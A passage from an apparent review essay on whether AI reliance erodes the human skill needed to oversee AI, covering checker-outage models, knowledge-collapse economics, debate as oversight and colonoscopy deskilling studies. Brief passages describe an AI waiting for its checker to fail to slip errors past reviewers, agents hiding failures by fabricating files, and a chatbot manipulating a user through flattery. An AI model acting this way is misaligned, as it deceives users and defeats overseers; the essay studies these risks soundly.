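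The strong checker raises detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. When it first fails, the human reviewers behind it catch 21.5% of errors instead of 75.0%. People with no training for the task would catch 12.6%, so these reviewers have kept very little of their skill. They recover fairly quickly because the employer starts rebuilding that skill at once.

All these figures are outputs of a model, not measurements. Gan and Gan chose the costs, the failure rate and the speed of forgetting (15% per period) for illustration, and a "period" could be a week or a year. The closest evidence they cite is a study in which doctors found fewer growths in colonoscopies done without AI after AI assistance was introduced than before. That result is consistent with lost skill but doesn't establish it.

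Averaged over working periods and outages, the employer with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the employer with the weak one. Its choice is therefore reasonable if errors arrive at a steady rate, but much worse if they cluster in outages. A software update, for example, might disable the checker and introduce bugs at the same time. An AI system trying to get something past its overseers would wait for the checker to fail, when the reviewers miss 78.5% of errors. Gan and Gan do not model an AI that chooses its moment, but they point out that a fixed minimum standard would hold whenever the AI acted. Requiring reviewers to catch at least half of all errors in any outage would add about 15% to the costs of the employer with the strong checker, and nothing to the costs of the other two.

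An employer can also accept more false alarms during an outage. If reviewers who work behind the strong checker may flag 20% of sound work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors when the checker fails. Employers that bear only part of the harm do worse. With the medium checker, an employer that bears 30% of the harm maintains so little of its reviewers' skill that they start out catching 23% of errors instead of 50%.

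The result depends on reviewers and the checker supplying separate evidence about the same errors. If the checker gives ambiguous warnings that only an expert can interpret, improving it could make expertise more valuable. If reviewers are useful only during outages, a better checker does not by itself reduce the value of their skill. If reviewers and the checker make the same mistakes, as people who fear lock-in expect, adding up their evidence overstates how well they catch errors together.

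### Retraining after the failure

In the table, training takes effect in the very next period. Real training is usually slower, and Gan and Gan give a separate example to show what a delay costs. Suppose a task requires a capability of 1, people lose 10% of theirs each period, and training that starts when the checker fails first helps four periods later. The team has to get through the decision at the moment of failure and the next three with the skill it already has. If it starts at exactly 1, it has 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729, and falls short every time after the first. To have 1 left at the fourth decision, it must start with

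1 / 0.9³ = 1.372,

or 37% more than the task requires. With a delay of eight periods, it would need 2.09. The reserve can be smaller if trainees already in the pipeline finish in time, if the outage is short, or if checking by hand during the outage restores some skill. Otherwise, a plan to retrain people once the checker has failed does nothing for the decisions they must make in the meantime.

### When everyone cuts back

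An employer that has let its staff's skills decline can hire from elsewhere, but only if people elsewhere have kept up those skills. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens if everyone puts less effort into learning at once. This model is separate from the one of AI aggregators that favoured slow retraining, which Acemoglu also worked on.

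Decisions in the model need both general knowledge, which applies to everybody, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, which concerns one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms. The same effort often produces both. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug repairs her own system and also learns something that other engineers could use. Her reward is the repair, and since a clear public write-up would mostly help strangers, that benefit hardly affects how hard she works.

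Acemoglu and colleagues represent each kind of knowledge as a number that people try to estimate. A person's effort gives her a private signal about her own case and adds a little to a public signal about the general state of the world, which the next generation inherits. The general state also drifts, as new diseases and financial products appear, so old knowledge goes out of date. If *X* is the precision of general knowledge, then

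1 / (next X) = 1 / (X + public evidence from this generation's effort) + drift.

In the model, AI advises a person on her individual case. Her reward for effort depends on the chance that general knowledge is good enough to use, multiplied by how much effort improves her understanding of that case. More general knowledge therefore encourages effort, while more accurate AI advice discourages it by leaving less for her effort to improve.

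Whether knowledge can collapse depends on how sharply people reduce their effort when the reward falls, which economists call the elasticity of effort. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward cuts effort by about a third. The basic model contains a self-reinforcing trap only if the elasticity is above 4. When general knowledge (*X*) is scarce, drift destroys an amount proportional to *X*², so halving *X* cuts the effort needed for upkeep to a quarter. The reward for effort is proportional to √*X*, so halving *X* divides the effort people actually make by 2 to the power of half the elasticity. At an elasticity of 2, effort only halves, which is a smaller drop than the drop in upkeep, so knowledge recovers. At an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, and the next generation inherits even less than the last.

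When the elasticity is above 4 and the accuracy of AI advice is below a critical level, a society can settle at a high level of knowledge or fall to zero, depending on whether it starts above or below a tipping point. More accurate advice raises the tipping point. Past the critical accuracy, the high level disappears and every society ends at zero, in complete knowledge collapse. The AI's advice on each case is still just as accurate, but nobody has the general knowledge needed to use it. When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate advice lowers the level at which knowledge settles, but there is no tipping point below which knowledge falls to zero.

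The collapse is this severe because, in the model, context-specific knowledge has no value on its own. That assumption seems too strong for ordinary use, since a patient can benefit from the right pill without understanding the disease. It fits oversight better, because a doctor who doesn't understand the disease can pass on the AI's recommendation but can't tell whether it is wrong.

### Why less precise advice could help

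All else equal, more accurate advice always benefits the person who gets it. But the effort she saves would have added to what everyone knows, and she has no reason to consider that loss. Improving poor advice can help a lot and may displace little general knowledge. Once advice is excellent, though, further improvement hardly changes anyone's decisions, while the general knowledge it displaces would have improved all of them. Acemoglu and colleagues prove, under a mild technical condition, that long-run welfare peaks at a limited level of accuracy and falls beyond it.

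The paper concludes that a regulator could improve welfare by adding random noise to AI advice. If knowledge has already fallen below the tipping point, the regulator would first suppress the advice completely so that people have to learn for themselves, and later allow it up to a permanent cap. A plain-language summary from the MIT Stone Center calls this two-phase policy necessary in general, but the paper notes that the initial ban is unnecessary if the stock of knowledge is high enough.

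The cap would be hard to set. In a very large, well-connected community, the best accuracy approaches 1/α of the accuracy at which collapse becomes inevitable, where α describes how steeply the burden of effort rises. An elasticity above 4 means that α is below 1.25, so the fraction is more than 80%. A regulator who aimed for the best level but overshot it by a quarter and stayed there would cause a collapse.

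In the model, pooling human knowledge better, through public forums or open repositories, always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. But the benefit is limited, because the AI accuracy that a community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of how widely it shares knowledge.

### What the critics dispute

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that private effort has public benefits and that AI could reduce those benefits. The objection they call most fundamental is that the model by Acemoglu and colleagues fixes the two kinds of knowledge in advance, so it can't include new skills that AI creates. They also object that the result depends on the elasticity of effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues never measure. Doctors, lawyers and engineers keep learning because of licensing, liability, reputation and pride in their work, as well as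 for the immediate reward. The elasticity probably differs widely between fields, so using one number for a whole society could mislead.

The weakest point in the case for collapse is that it requires an elasticity above 4, which is a very strong response. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves say that professional standards can keep effort steady. But the threshold changes in an extension of their model that lets people's public contributions shrink faster or slower than their effort. If halving effort cuts the contribution to a quarter, the trap appears at an elasticity of 2. Contributions could fall that fast if busy people stop writing up what they learn well before they stop learning.

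Activity on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, according to a study cited by Kallel and El Louadi. They point out that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis. In that case the programmers may still have their skills, but other people can no longer learn from their discussions.

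They suggest testing the theory by watching whether AI advice gets worse in heavily automated fields. This would be informative about AI, but it isn't a fair test of the original equations, which treat the accuracy of the advice as constant. They also propose a better test, which compares groups that adopted AI at different times and records how much people contribute publicly and how many stop contributing altogether.

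Kallel and El Louadi also object that AI can produce general knowledge. They give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, whose predictions any biologist can use. AI can also help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, so less effort yields more public knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues address part of this objection in another extension of their model, where a steady supply of knowledge from AI keeps general knowledge from falling to zero, although more accurate advice on individual cases still lowers the level at which it settles. The objection is a strong reply to the fear that a collapse of knowledge will harm society, but a weaker reply to the fear about oversight, because more AI discoveries don't provide more people who can check them.

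Few of these critics defend the proposal to limit accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi note that no developer wants to make its product worse, and that any that did so alone would lose customers to rivals. A global limit would require governments to agree on what accuracy means and to inspect each other's companies. Rules for a single profession are more realistic, since many professions already regulate how their members give advice. Fetzer conjectures in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop* that the model understates the danger, because markets pay well for predictions about individuals and poorly for checking and replication, but he gives no estimate.

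Other critics question the model's account of why people learn. Everyone in it lives for one period and makes an effort only for the immediate payoff, which leaves out other motives, most obviously curiosity. *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems* builds on the idea that learning something can reveal more gaps in a person's knowledge than it fills, which gives people a reason to keep learning even after AI has answered their original question.

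 The same 2026 framework also lets people's willingness to make an effort drift over time, so curiosity is not a guarantee.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins argues that the model leaves out older people. Anthropologists have suggested that humans live long past childbearing age partly because grandmothers helped to keep their grandchildren alive. Robbins sees a similar role for experienced practitioners who teach, maintain standards and correct mistakes. They do this for their apprentices and their reputations, so AI advice on individual cases does not remove their motive. Since generations overlap, their work would keep general knowledge above zero even if every novice stopped making an effort.

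The mathematics supports Robbins on that point, because a steady contribution from elders enters the equations the same way as a steady supply of knowledge from AI. But it guarantees only that some knowledge survives, and a small group of elders might sustain very little. Robbins proposes senior posts in medicine, law, engineering and education for people who would evaluate and correct what AI produces. Those posts would need a continuing supply of people with decades of practice, and today's elders got that practice by doing the work that novices now hand to AI. Bainbridge saw the same problem in plants that relied on former manual operators.

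## The view that human judgment will adapt or improve

Robbins's elders learned their professions without AI, but they had calculators, databases and search engines, each of which had taken over work that an earlier generation did by hand. Some researchers expect people to adjust to AI in the same way. Others think AI will leave people better informed, or that oversight can work well even if individual overseers get worse at it.

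### Earlier tools and earlier alarms

Worry about thinking tools goes back at least to Plato's *Phaedrus*. In its fable, retold in WIRED's *The Myth of Technophobia*, the Egyptian god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus, who complains that it will weaken his subjects' memory. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the printing press, the telephone and the internet provoked similar fears. In their view, people benefited overall, since printing spread general knowledge widely and calculators raised the level of work that mathematicians had to do. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, traces the same pattern through novels, radios and smartphones, and argues that the money spent researching each scare has often achieved little.

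Kallel and El Louadi conclude only that a run of false alarms should make people slower to believe the next alarm. That seems right, but even if writing, printing, the telephone and the internet count as four comparable false alarms, Laplace's rule of succession (a standard way to estimate a probability from a few cases) gives the fifth alarm a one-in-six chance of being correct.

Thamus, the king in Plato's *Phaedrus*, may have been right that writing weakens memory. Literate people seldom learn long texts by heart, and hardly anyone minds, because books store them reliably. This precedent is weaker for AI oversight. Nobody relies on people's long division to catch faulty calculators, but overseers may need the skills that AI is replacing in order to check the AI.

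Optimists can answer that people will develop other skills. Kallel and El Louadi suggest dividing general knowledge into facts, procedures, an understanding of causes, and the ability to frame problems and judge answers, including a machine's. They think AI replaces the first two most easily and the last least easily. If people spend the time they save on framing and judging, they could become better overseers even if they forget much of what they knew.

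### Language models as a cultural technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) develop the comparison with older tools most fully in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They argue that a large model is better understood as a new way of using information other people have accumulated than as an intelligent agent. Shalizi (2025), a co-author of the paper, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind, as writing, printing and sound recording did.

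Farrell and colleagues also compare models with markets and bureaucracies, which compress what millions of people know into something usable. A copper buyer needs to know the price, but not the mines, strikes and shipping costs behind it. A language model similarly compresses a huge amount of writing. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on thousands of earlier applicants, and on the workers who rated the model's answers.

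Compressing information into a summary loses some of it. Central banks, for example, used to follow the financial economy through a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the 2008 crisis was building up. Language models are most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. A reviewer who thinks of a model as a summary of its training data knows roughly where to distrust it, which is more useful than a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

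Societies also built institutions to limit the harm from older technologies, such as editors, peer review and libel law for print, and deposit insurance and securities regulators for markets. Farrell and colleagues stress that these took sustained effort and constant revision. They also tended to come late. The United States set up federal deposit insurance in 1933 and the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934, after the 1929 crash and the bank failures. This history supports the claim that people adapt, but not necessarily before the damage is done.

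In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them bigger would not change this. That claim is outdated, because developers now sell agents, built on such models, that plan and carry out long tasks. The paper's comparison with print and markets still holds, since a system can act while depending on what other people wrote, but it no longer covers everything an overseer has to deal with.

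In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), the philosopher Andy Clark argues that humans naturally build thinking systems that are partly biological and partly not. On that view, a person's "unaided" ability was never quite the right measure, because people have always used outside aids to think.

### What happened with search engines

Search engines are the closest precedent that psychologists have studied in detail. In 2011, Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported in *Science* that people remembered less of the information they expected to be able to look up later, but were better at remembering where to find it, which became known as the Google effect. In another of their four experiments, people were slower to name the colour of printed words such as "Google" after hard trivia questions, apparently because not knowing an answer made them think of the internet.

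The colour-naming result has not held up. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, describes a large replication project that tested 234 people, compared with 46 in the original, and found no effect. Sparrow objected that the replication showed words more than once and reused her computer terms from 2006, which she now considered obsolete. Hesselmann then ran the experiment again in German with current words, each shown once. His results were about five times as likely if the effect did not exist as if it did.

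The memory result has held up better. Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, found that after a practice round in which saving worked reliably, people remembered facts less well if they had saved them on a computer than if they had deleted them. The difference disappeared when saving had been unreliable in the practice round.

Forgetting one thing can help people learn another. The Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information* describes experiments in which students studied a list of ten nouns in a file, saved the file or closed it without saving, and then studied a second list. They remembered more of the second list if they had saved the first, but not if they thought the saved file might be lost. The two studies had only 20 and 48 students, and memorising nouns is very different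 from reviewing an analysis.

Averaging all this research is not very informative. *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) combined 35 comparisons and reported a moderate overall effect, but the individual results ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations. It also mixed memory tests with brain measurements and people's confidence in their own mental abilities, so the average is a poor measure of the effect on memory in particular.

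These experiments give the adaptation view some support. People stop memorizing what they trust a machine to keep, and continue to memorize it if they have seen the machine fail. But Schooler and Storm's participants learned of the failures in a practice round. An overseer whose automated checker fails once in several years gets no such practice, and she may not notice when it does fail. People can also misjudge what they remember. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites experiments by Fisher, Goddu and Keil in which searching the internet led people to overrate the knowledge in their own heads. It suggests that chatbots may strengthen this illusion, because a fluent explanation resembles the user's own reasoning.

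### When the tool also does the reasoning

Mitchell and colleagues consider the argument that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete, and that today's findings describe a temporary phase. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise, often partway through a plan she has to keep in mind.

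If the biologist who approved the dropped outliers had typed her question into a search engine, she would probably have found one page that recommended removing outliers and another that warned against doing it after seeing the results. She would have had to work out why they disagreed. The agent instead gave her a finished analysis, with the disagreement already settled. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) makes a similar point about spreadsheets, whose formulas let users inspect their own assumptions. Kallel and El Louadi are sceptical about past alarms, but they also accept that AI is the first tool to offer a substitute for drawing one's own conclusions.

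People who expect adaptation can accept all this and still dispute the conclusion. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) agrees that AI composes thoughts as well as storing information and calculating, but leaves open whether the old pattern will break. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) argues that earlier tools reorganised mental work more than they damaged it, and blames "unstructured delegation", in which people hand over work without deciding which parts to keep. The biologist could have asked the agent to list its choices before running the analysis, and decided on the outliers herself. On this view, the outcome depends on habits and product design, both of which can change.

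Mitchell and colleagues' best reply is that they doubt human judgment has time to adapt, because agents gain abilities faster than researchers can study their effects on people. Users of search engines learned to judge a kind of product that stayed broadly the same for years, but a reviewer who has just learned which mistakes an agent tends to make may find that the next version makes different ones.

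### When a change of mind is an improvement

People who know little make poor overseers with or without AI, so AI could improve oversight by informing them. Chatbots can give people information they would not have looked up, and in experiments by Costello and colleagues, conversations with one reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Chatbots can also teach skills. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) cites a study of customer-support workers who kept some of the gains from their AI assistant when it was down. Changing what people believe is therefore not harmful in itself, and anyone who wants to measure harm from AI needs a way to tell good influence from bad.

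Philosophers distinguish between giving people reasons and steering them. Suppose Ruth and Sam both drop their opposition to a carbon tax after talking to a chatbot. Ruth learned that the government would refund the money to households, worked out what her household would pay, and decided she could support the tax. Sam's chatbot had inferred that he likes to be thought generous, so it praised the generosity of people who support the tax and left out the objections most likely to trouble him. Everything Sam read may have been true, and he ended up with the same opinion as Ruth, but the chatbot changed his mind by exploiting his wish to be thought generous rather than by giving him a reason that bears on the tax, like the refund that persuaded Ruth.

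A rough test is to tell each of them exactly how the conversation worked. Ruth would have no reason to reconsider, but Sam probably would. The test is imperfect because some people don't mind flattery even when they know about it, and every explanation leaves something out. Still, it shows why accuracy checks alone can't detect manipulation.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, distinguish this concern about autonomy from two others: that influence may tilt the political balance towards one side, and that it may have no connection with the truth. An influence can be acceptable in one respect and bad in another. A chatbot could trick people into true beliefs, or give someone honest reasons for a false one, which is roughly what happened to the biologist. Nobody manipulated her, and she might well have approved of the way she learned statistics, but it still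 made her judgment worse. For oversight, then, the influence has to be legitimate and its content has to be right.

Someone has to set a standard for how chatbots influence people, because developers can't train a chatbot to answer questions without having any influence. People disagree about which way a chatbot should move opinion on an issue such as a carbon tax, so Hewitt and colleagues look for a process that both sides could accept. They choose deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. Participants hear from people who disagree with them, and those who change their minds probably do so for reasons they have considered.

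Hewitt and colleagues then compared these changes of opinion with those that followed conversations with chatbots, and found them broadly similar in direction. Deliberation is an attractive standard because of how it works, but the comparison only covers the opinions people end up with. A chatbot that flattered people into the opinions that deliberation produces would do as well in the comparison as one that informed them. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that similar results can come from different mechanisms, and advise against training models to match the benchmark. A mismatch is therefore more informative than a match, since it gives a reason to look for bias or manipulation.

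### Good influence that removes a later safeguard

A harder problem arises when each conversation is fine on its own. Suppose a chatbot gives excellent answers about medicines for five years. Its users reasonably trust it and stop reading the leaflets or asking the pharmacist. Some pharmacists start using it too. In the sixth year, an update makes its advice on drug interactions worse. Few people now have another source to check it against, and those who do may assume that the other source is wrong. Each of the earlier conversations would have passed a test, because the harm comes from people having stopped using other sources.

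One argument for this view is that people have always depended on experts they couldn't check. Most patients can't assess a pharmacist's advice, but regulators, rival experts and courts can. Another argument is that AI systems can strengthen people's ability to oversee them instead of removing it. A chatbot that teaches a user to ask whether a drug trial had a comparison group makes her better able to catch its later mistakes, whereas one that only tells her whether the drug works does not. Product designers can choose either approach, though giving only the answer is quicker and users may prefer it.

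Outside monitoring could also catch a decline that users miss, and Hewitt and colleagues intend their benchmark partly for this. But the benchmark will become outdated. It uses polls from 2019 to 2023, when few participants could have formed their political views with a chatbot's help, and new issues will need new polls. If the participants, the experts and the people who write the briefings all consult the same models by then, their opinions will shift with the models and won't provide an independent check on them. Outside monitoring therefore protects people only while some of the outsiders learn from sources other than those models.

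### Oversight that doesn't depend on unaided skill

Another response is that oversight need not depend on what one person can do alone, just as auditors are not expected to add up columns in their heads. On this view, AI can do much of the checking, better systems will need less checking, and organisations can make up for the weaknesses of the people in them.

The argument for using AI as a checker is that people find it easier to recognise a fault that someone points out than to find it themselves. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei built on this by proposing that two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, and that training reward the winner. For example, if one system defends an analysis that runs to thousands of lines, the other can point to the line that drops four samples. The judge then has to decide only whether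 there was a good reason to drop them, without reading the rest. The method works if it is harder to defend a lie than to expose it.

The biologist might still get it wrong, because she believes that dropping outliers is normal. The opposing system could then argue about statistics, quote a textbook and perhaps change her mind. Debate reduces what a judge needs to know, but she must still be able to recognise the better argument. Checkers can also work without a judge. Anthropic's automatic check blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did, which is good evidence that replacing a bored person with a program can make a system safer.

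One argument is that better AI systems can reduce the number of errors that get through even if people become worse at checking. Suppose an agent makes ten harmful errors per thousand tasks and its overseers miss 20% of them, so two get through. If a better agent makes only one error per thousand tasks and its overseers have become so careless that they miss 80% of errors, an average of 0.8 gets through.

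It is hard to know whether the agent makes only one error per thousand tasks. In this example its overseers would catch 0.2 errors per thousand tasks, but they would catch the same number if the agent made five errors and they missed 96% of them. A fall in detected errors can therefore mean that the system has improved, that the overseers have declined, or both. Mitchell and colleagues add that some agents have hidden their failures, for example by fabricating files. They also doubt that preference training will make oversight unnecessary, because users prefer fluent and confident answers even when such answers make users less critical. They would accept approvals as a training signal only if developers compared them with an independent measure of how well people were checking.

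### Helpers that make the same mistakes

An AI checker is also less useful if it shares errors with the system it checks. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors: 90 are slips and 10 come from a misconception common in training text. A checker trained on similar text catches 95% of the slips and none of the errors from the misconception. A human reviewer with a different background catches half of the errors that reach her.

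| Arrangement | Faults that get through |
|---|---|
| Checker alone | 14.5 |
| Improved checker alone (catches 99% of slips) | 10.9 |
| Original checker, then the independent reviewer | 7.25 |
| Original checker, then a reviewer who shares the misconception | 12.25 |

Adding a mediocre reviewer with independent judgment helps more than greatly improving the checker, but adding one who has picked up the misconception helps less. The numbers are invented, but at least ten faults remain however good the checker gets at catching slips.

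The natural reply is to use checkers that differ from one another. Farrell and colleagues suggest building groups of models with different perspectives that debate and look for gaps in human expertise. Proof checkers and laboratory measurements differ even more, since they don't learn from text. The reply is persuasive where such checks exist. Elsewhere, models from rival companies may have learned from much the same web pages, so their opinions may not be independent. Someone has to test whether the checkers fail on the same cases, using known faults that none of the checkers helped identify.

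### Institutions built for fallible people

Farrell and Shalizi develop the institutional argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They draw on Herbert Simon, a political scientist and pioneer of AI, who held that people can't pay enough attention or calculate well enough to find the best solution to most problems, so they settle for one that is good enough. Institutions help by dividing the work and directing each person's attention to a part she can handle. On this view, an overseer who can't understand a whole system is in the same position as any official in a large ministry, and she needs colleagues who cover what she misses. The legal scholar Johann Laux has proposed designs for AI oversight that assume overseers are fallible.

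Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI can take over all of officials' work. They argue that officials constantly have to choose between goals that can't be measured on a common scale. For example, the US agency that ran public works in the 1930s had to weigh stimulating the economy against helping unemployed people immediately. A checker can catch a mistake in the figures for either policy, but no amount of computing power makes one the correct choice. An overseer deciding whether a risk is acceptable faces the same kind of question.

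Institutions can also fail as a whole when everyone in them depends on the same summary. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar manipulation with AI. If senior officials use a language model to assess their juniors, the juniors will learn to write documents that get flattering reports from the model.

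They describe a milder case from nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. The system made a national market possible, but it also let the owners of grain elevators, who bought from farmers, mix just enough good grain into a poor batch for it to qualify for a higher grade. The farmers had trouble explaining to others how the scheme cheated them, but they knew what they had grown and delivered and could compare it with the grade they were paid for.

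## Does relying on AI weaken unaided skill?

The Chicago farmers knew their own grain, so they could tell that the elevator owners were cheating them. An overseer who works with AI every day might lose that kind of knowledge, never acquire it, or have it and not use it. Reports of "deskilling" often treat these three problems as one, although a single study can usually detect only one of them.

### Accepting a wrong answer

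Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. For *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), they gave 1,372 people puzzles on which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so the ball costs five cents, not ten. Some participants could ask a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to get some puzzles right and others wrong. In the first of three experiments, people with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback did not remove the effect.

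People without a chatbot solved more of those puzzles, so the 15-point loss can't come from a lack of ability. Participants could have worked the answers out themselves but deferred to the chatbot. The result doesn't show how well the same people would do alone the next day. The puzzles are also very different from professional review, where people know the subject and have something at stake.

Tsipursky describes a more realistic experiment, in which 758 knowledge workers did management consulting tasks. On 18 tasks that the researchers chose to suit the AI, people who used it did more work, faster and to a higher standard. On one complex problem chosen to be too hard for the AI, people who used it were 19% less likely to reach the correct solution than people who worked without it. A single problem is thin evidence, and a current model might solve it. The risk would then be in harder problems,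 where people are also less likely to notice a mistake.

The phrase "cognitive surrender" has since spread to education, where a researcher quoted by FutureEd uses it for students who let AI do their word problems. Students who copy answers also miss practice, which is a different worry from the single mistake a consultant makes by deferring to a wrong answer.

### Experienced doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence that experts can lose an ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which she finds at least one. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, as part of a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial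 intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) retrospectively compares 795 procedures done without the software in the three months before it arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each clinic after its arrival.

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of almost 28 years' experience. They still found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per procedure, which suggests that the extra growths they missed were mostly less serious.

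The patients changed between the two periods, which can make a before-and-after comparison misleading. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, but was also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. Other differences are harder to rule out. The clinics recorded no reason for the procedure in 37% of cases. In January 2022, Poland also suspended its national screening programme, which freed appointments for people on waiting lists, and the clinics did 1,382 diagnostic procedures in the second period compared with 795 in the first. Patients who had been able to wait may have been healthier in ways that age and sex don't capture.

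The procedures done with AI give this suspicion some support. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, lower than the 28.4% they had achieved without AI a few months earlier, although that difference could be chance. In randomised trials, similar software has raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials exaggerate the benefit, because doctors who use AI on some days get worse on the others. Their figures fit that explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that the second group of patients had fewer adenomas to find.

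The fall was also very uneven. The five women among the 19 doctors went from finding adenomas in 37.5% of patients to 22.4%, while the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, roughly two-thirds of them seen by the women. An unusually high rate often comes before a more ordinary one even when skill hasn't changed. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large drops at the two clinics that started highest.

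### Lost skill or a changed habit

If the AI did cause the fall, it seems more likely to have changed how doctors searched the screen than to have made them forget what an adenoma looks like. Three months is a short time for a doctor with decades of practice to forget that, particularly as doctors were still doing nearly half of these procedures unaided. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was running, and another in which doctors reading mammograms became worse at finding cancers when they expected help from AI. Doctors who get used to waiting for the software to draw a box may keep waiting when it is off.

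Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, suggest that doctors who trust the software to spot growths may be putting more effort into seeing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about the growths they find. They think this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or wrong. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the Polish data contain no evidence that the doctors improved at anything else. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs trials to find out whether the effect is real.

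A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Since then, a Norwegian trial has tested what happens when the software goes away for good. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The team counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

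| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The apparent gain among the less experienced doctors mostly reflects which of them did the procedures, since three of them did 25 or fewer in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of up to about five points, so a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed, though a fall as large as the Polish one is just outside the interval.

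The two results can both be right. Polish doctors were still using the software on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect may be temporary. But the experienced doctors in their trial found no more polyps with the software than without it, and some may have paid it too little attention to lose skill by relying on it. The trial also left out polyps under 5 mm, which could have hidden a loss if, as in Poland, doctors were mainly missing less serious growths. The less experienced doctors should have improved through ordinary practice in the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases, and because no group went without AI throughout, the trial can't show whether they would have improved more without it.

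A three-year study at a single centre, where doctors worked both with and without the software, had a similar result to the Norwegian one. Okumura and colleagues, who defend the study in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), found no decline in unaided detection, and the doctors with high detection rates kept their improved performance when they worked without AI. The study has the same difficulty as the Norwegian one, because doctors get better at colonoscopy over three years. Okumura and colleagues say the studies so far differ too much in length, population and method for firm conclusions.

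### What happens over years

The evidence on longer periods comes from older kinds of automation. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When their firm removed it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This looks much more like lost skill than the three-month colonoscopy result does, but it is a case study of one group with no comparison group.

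Aviation has better measurements. Gan and Gan cite simulator tests of 126 airline pilots, in which recent flying practice was a stronger predictor of how well pilots flew a precision approach by hand than total flying experience or time since flight school. Nobody assigned the pilots different amounts of practice, so the keener pilots may have practised more and also been better. Another simulator study found that pilots who relied on automation kept their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. This is discouraging for oversight, which is nearly all thinking. General research on unused skills also finds that people lose cognitive skills and skills that demand accuracy faster than physical ones.

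### Students who practise with a chatbot

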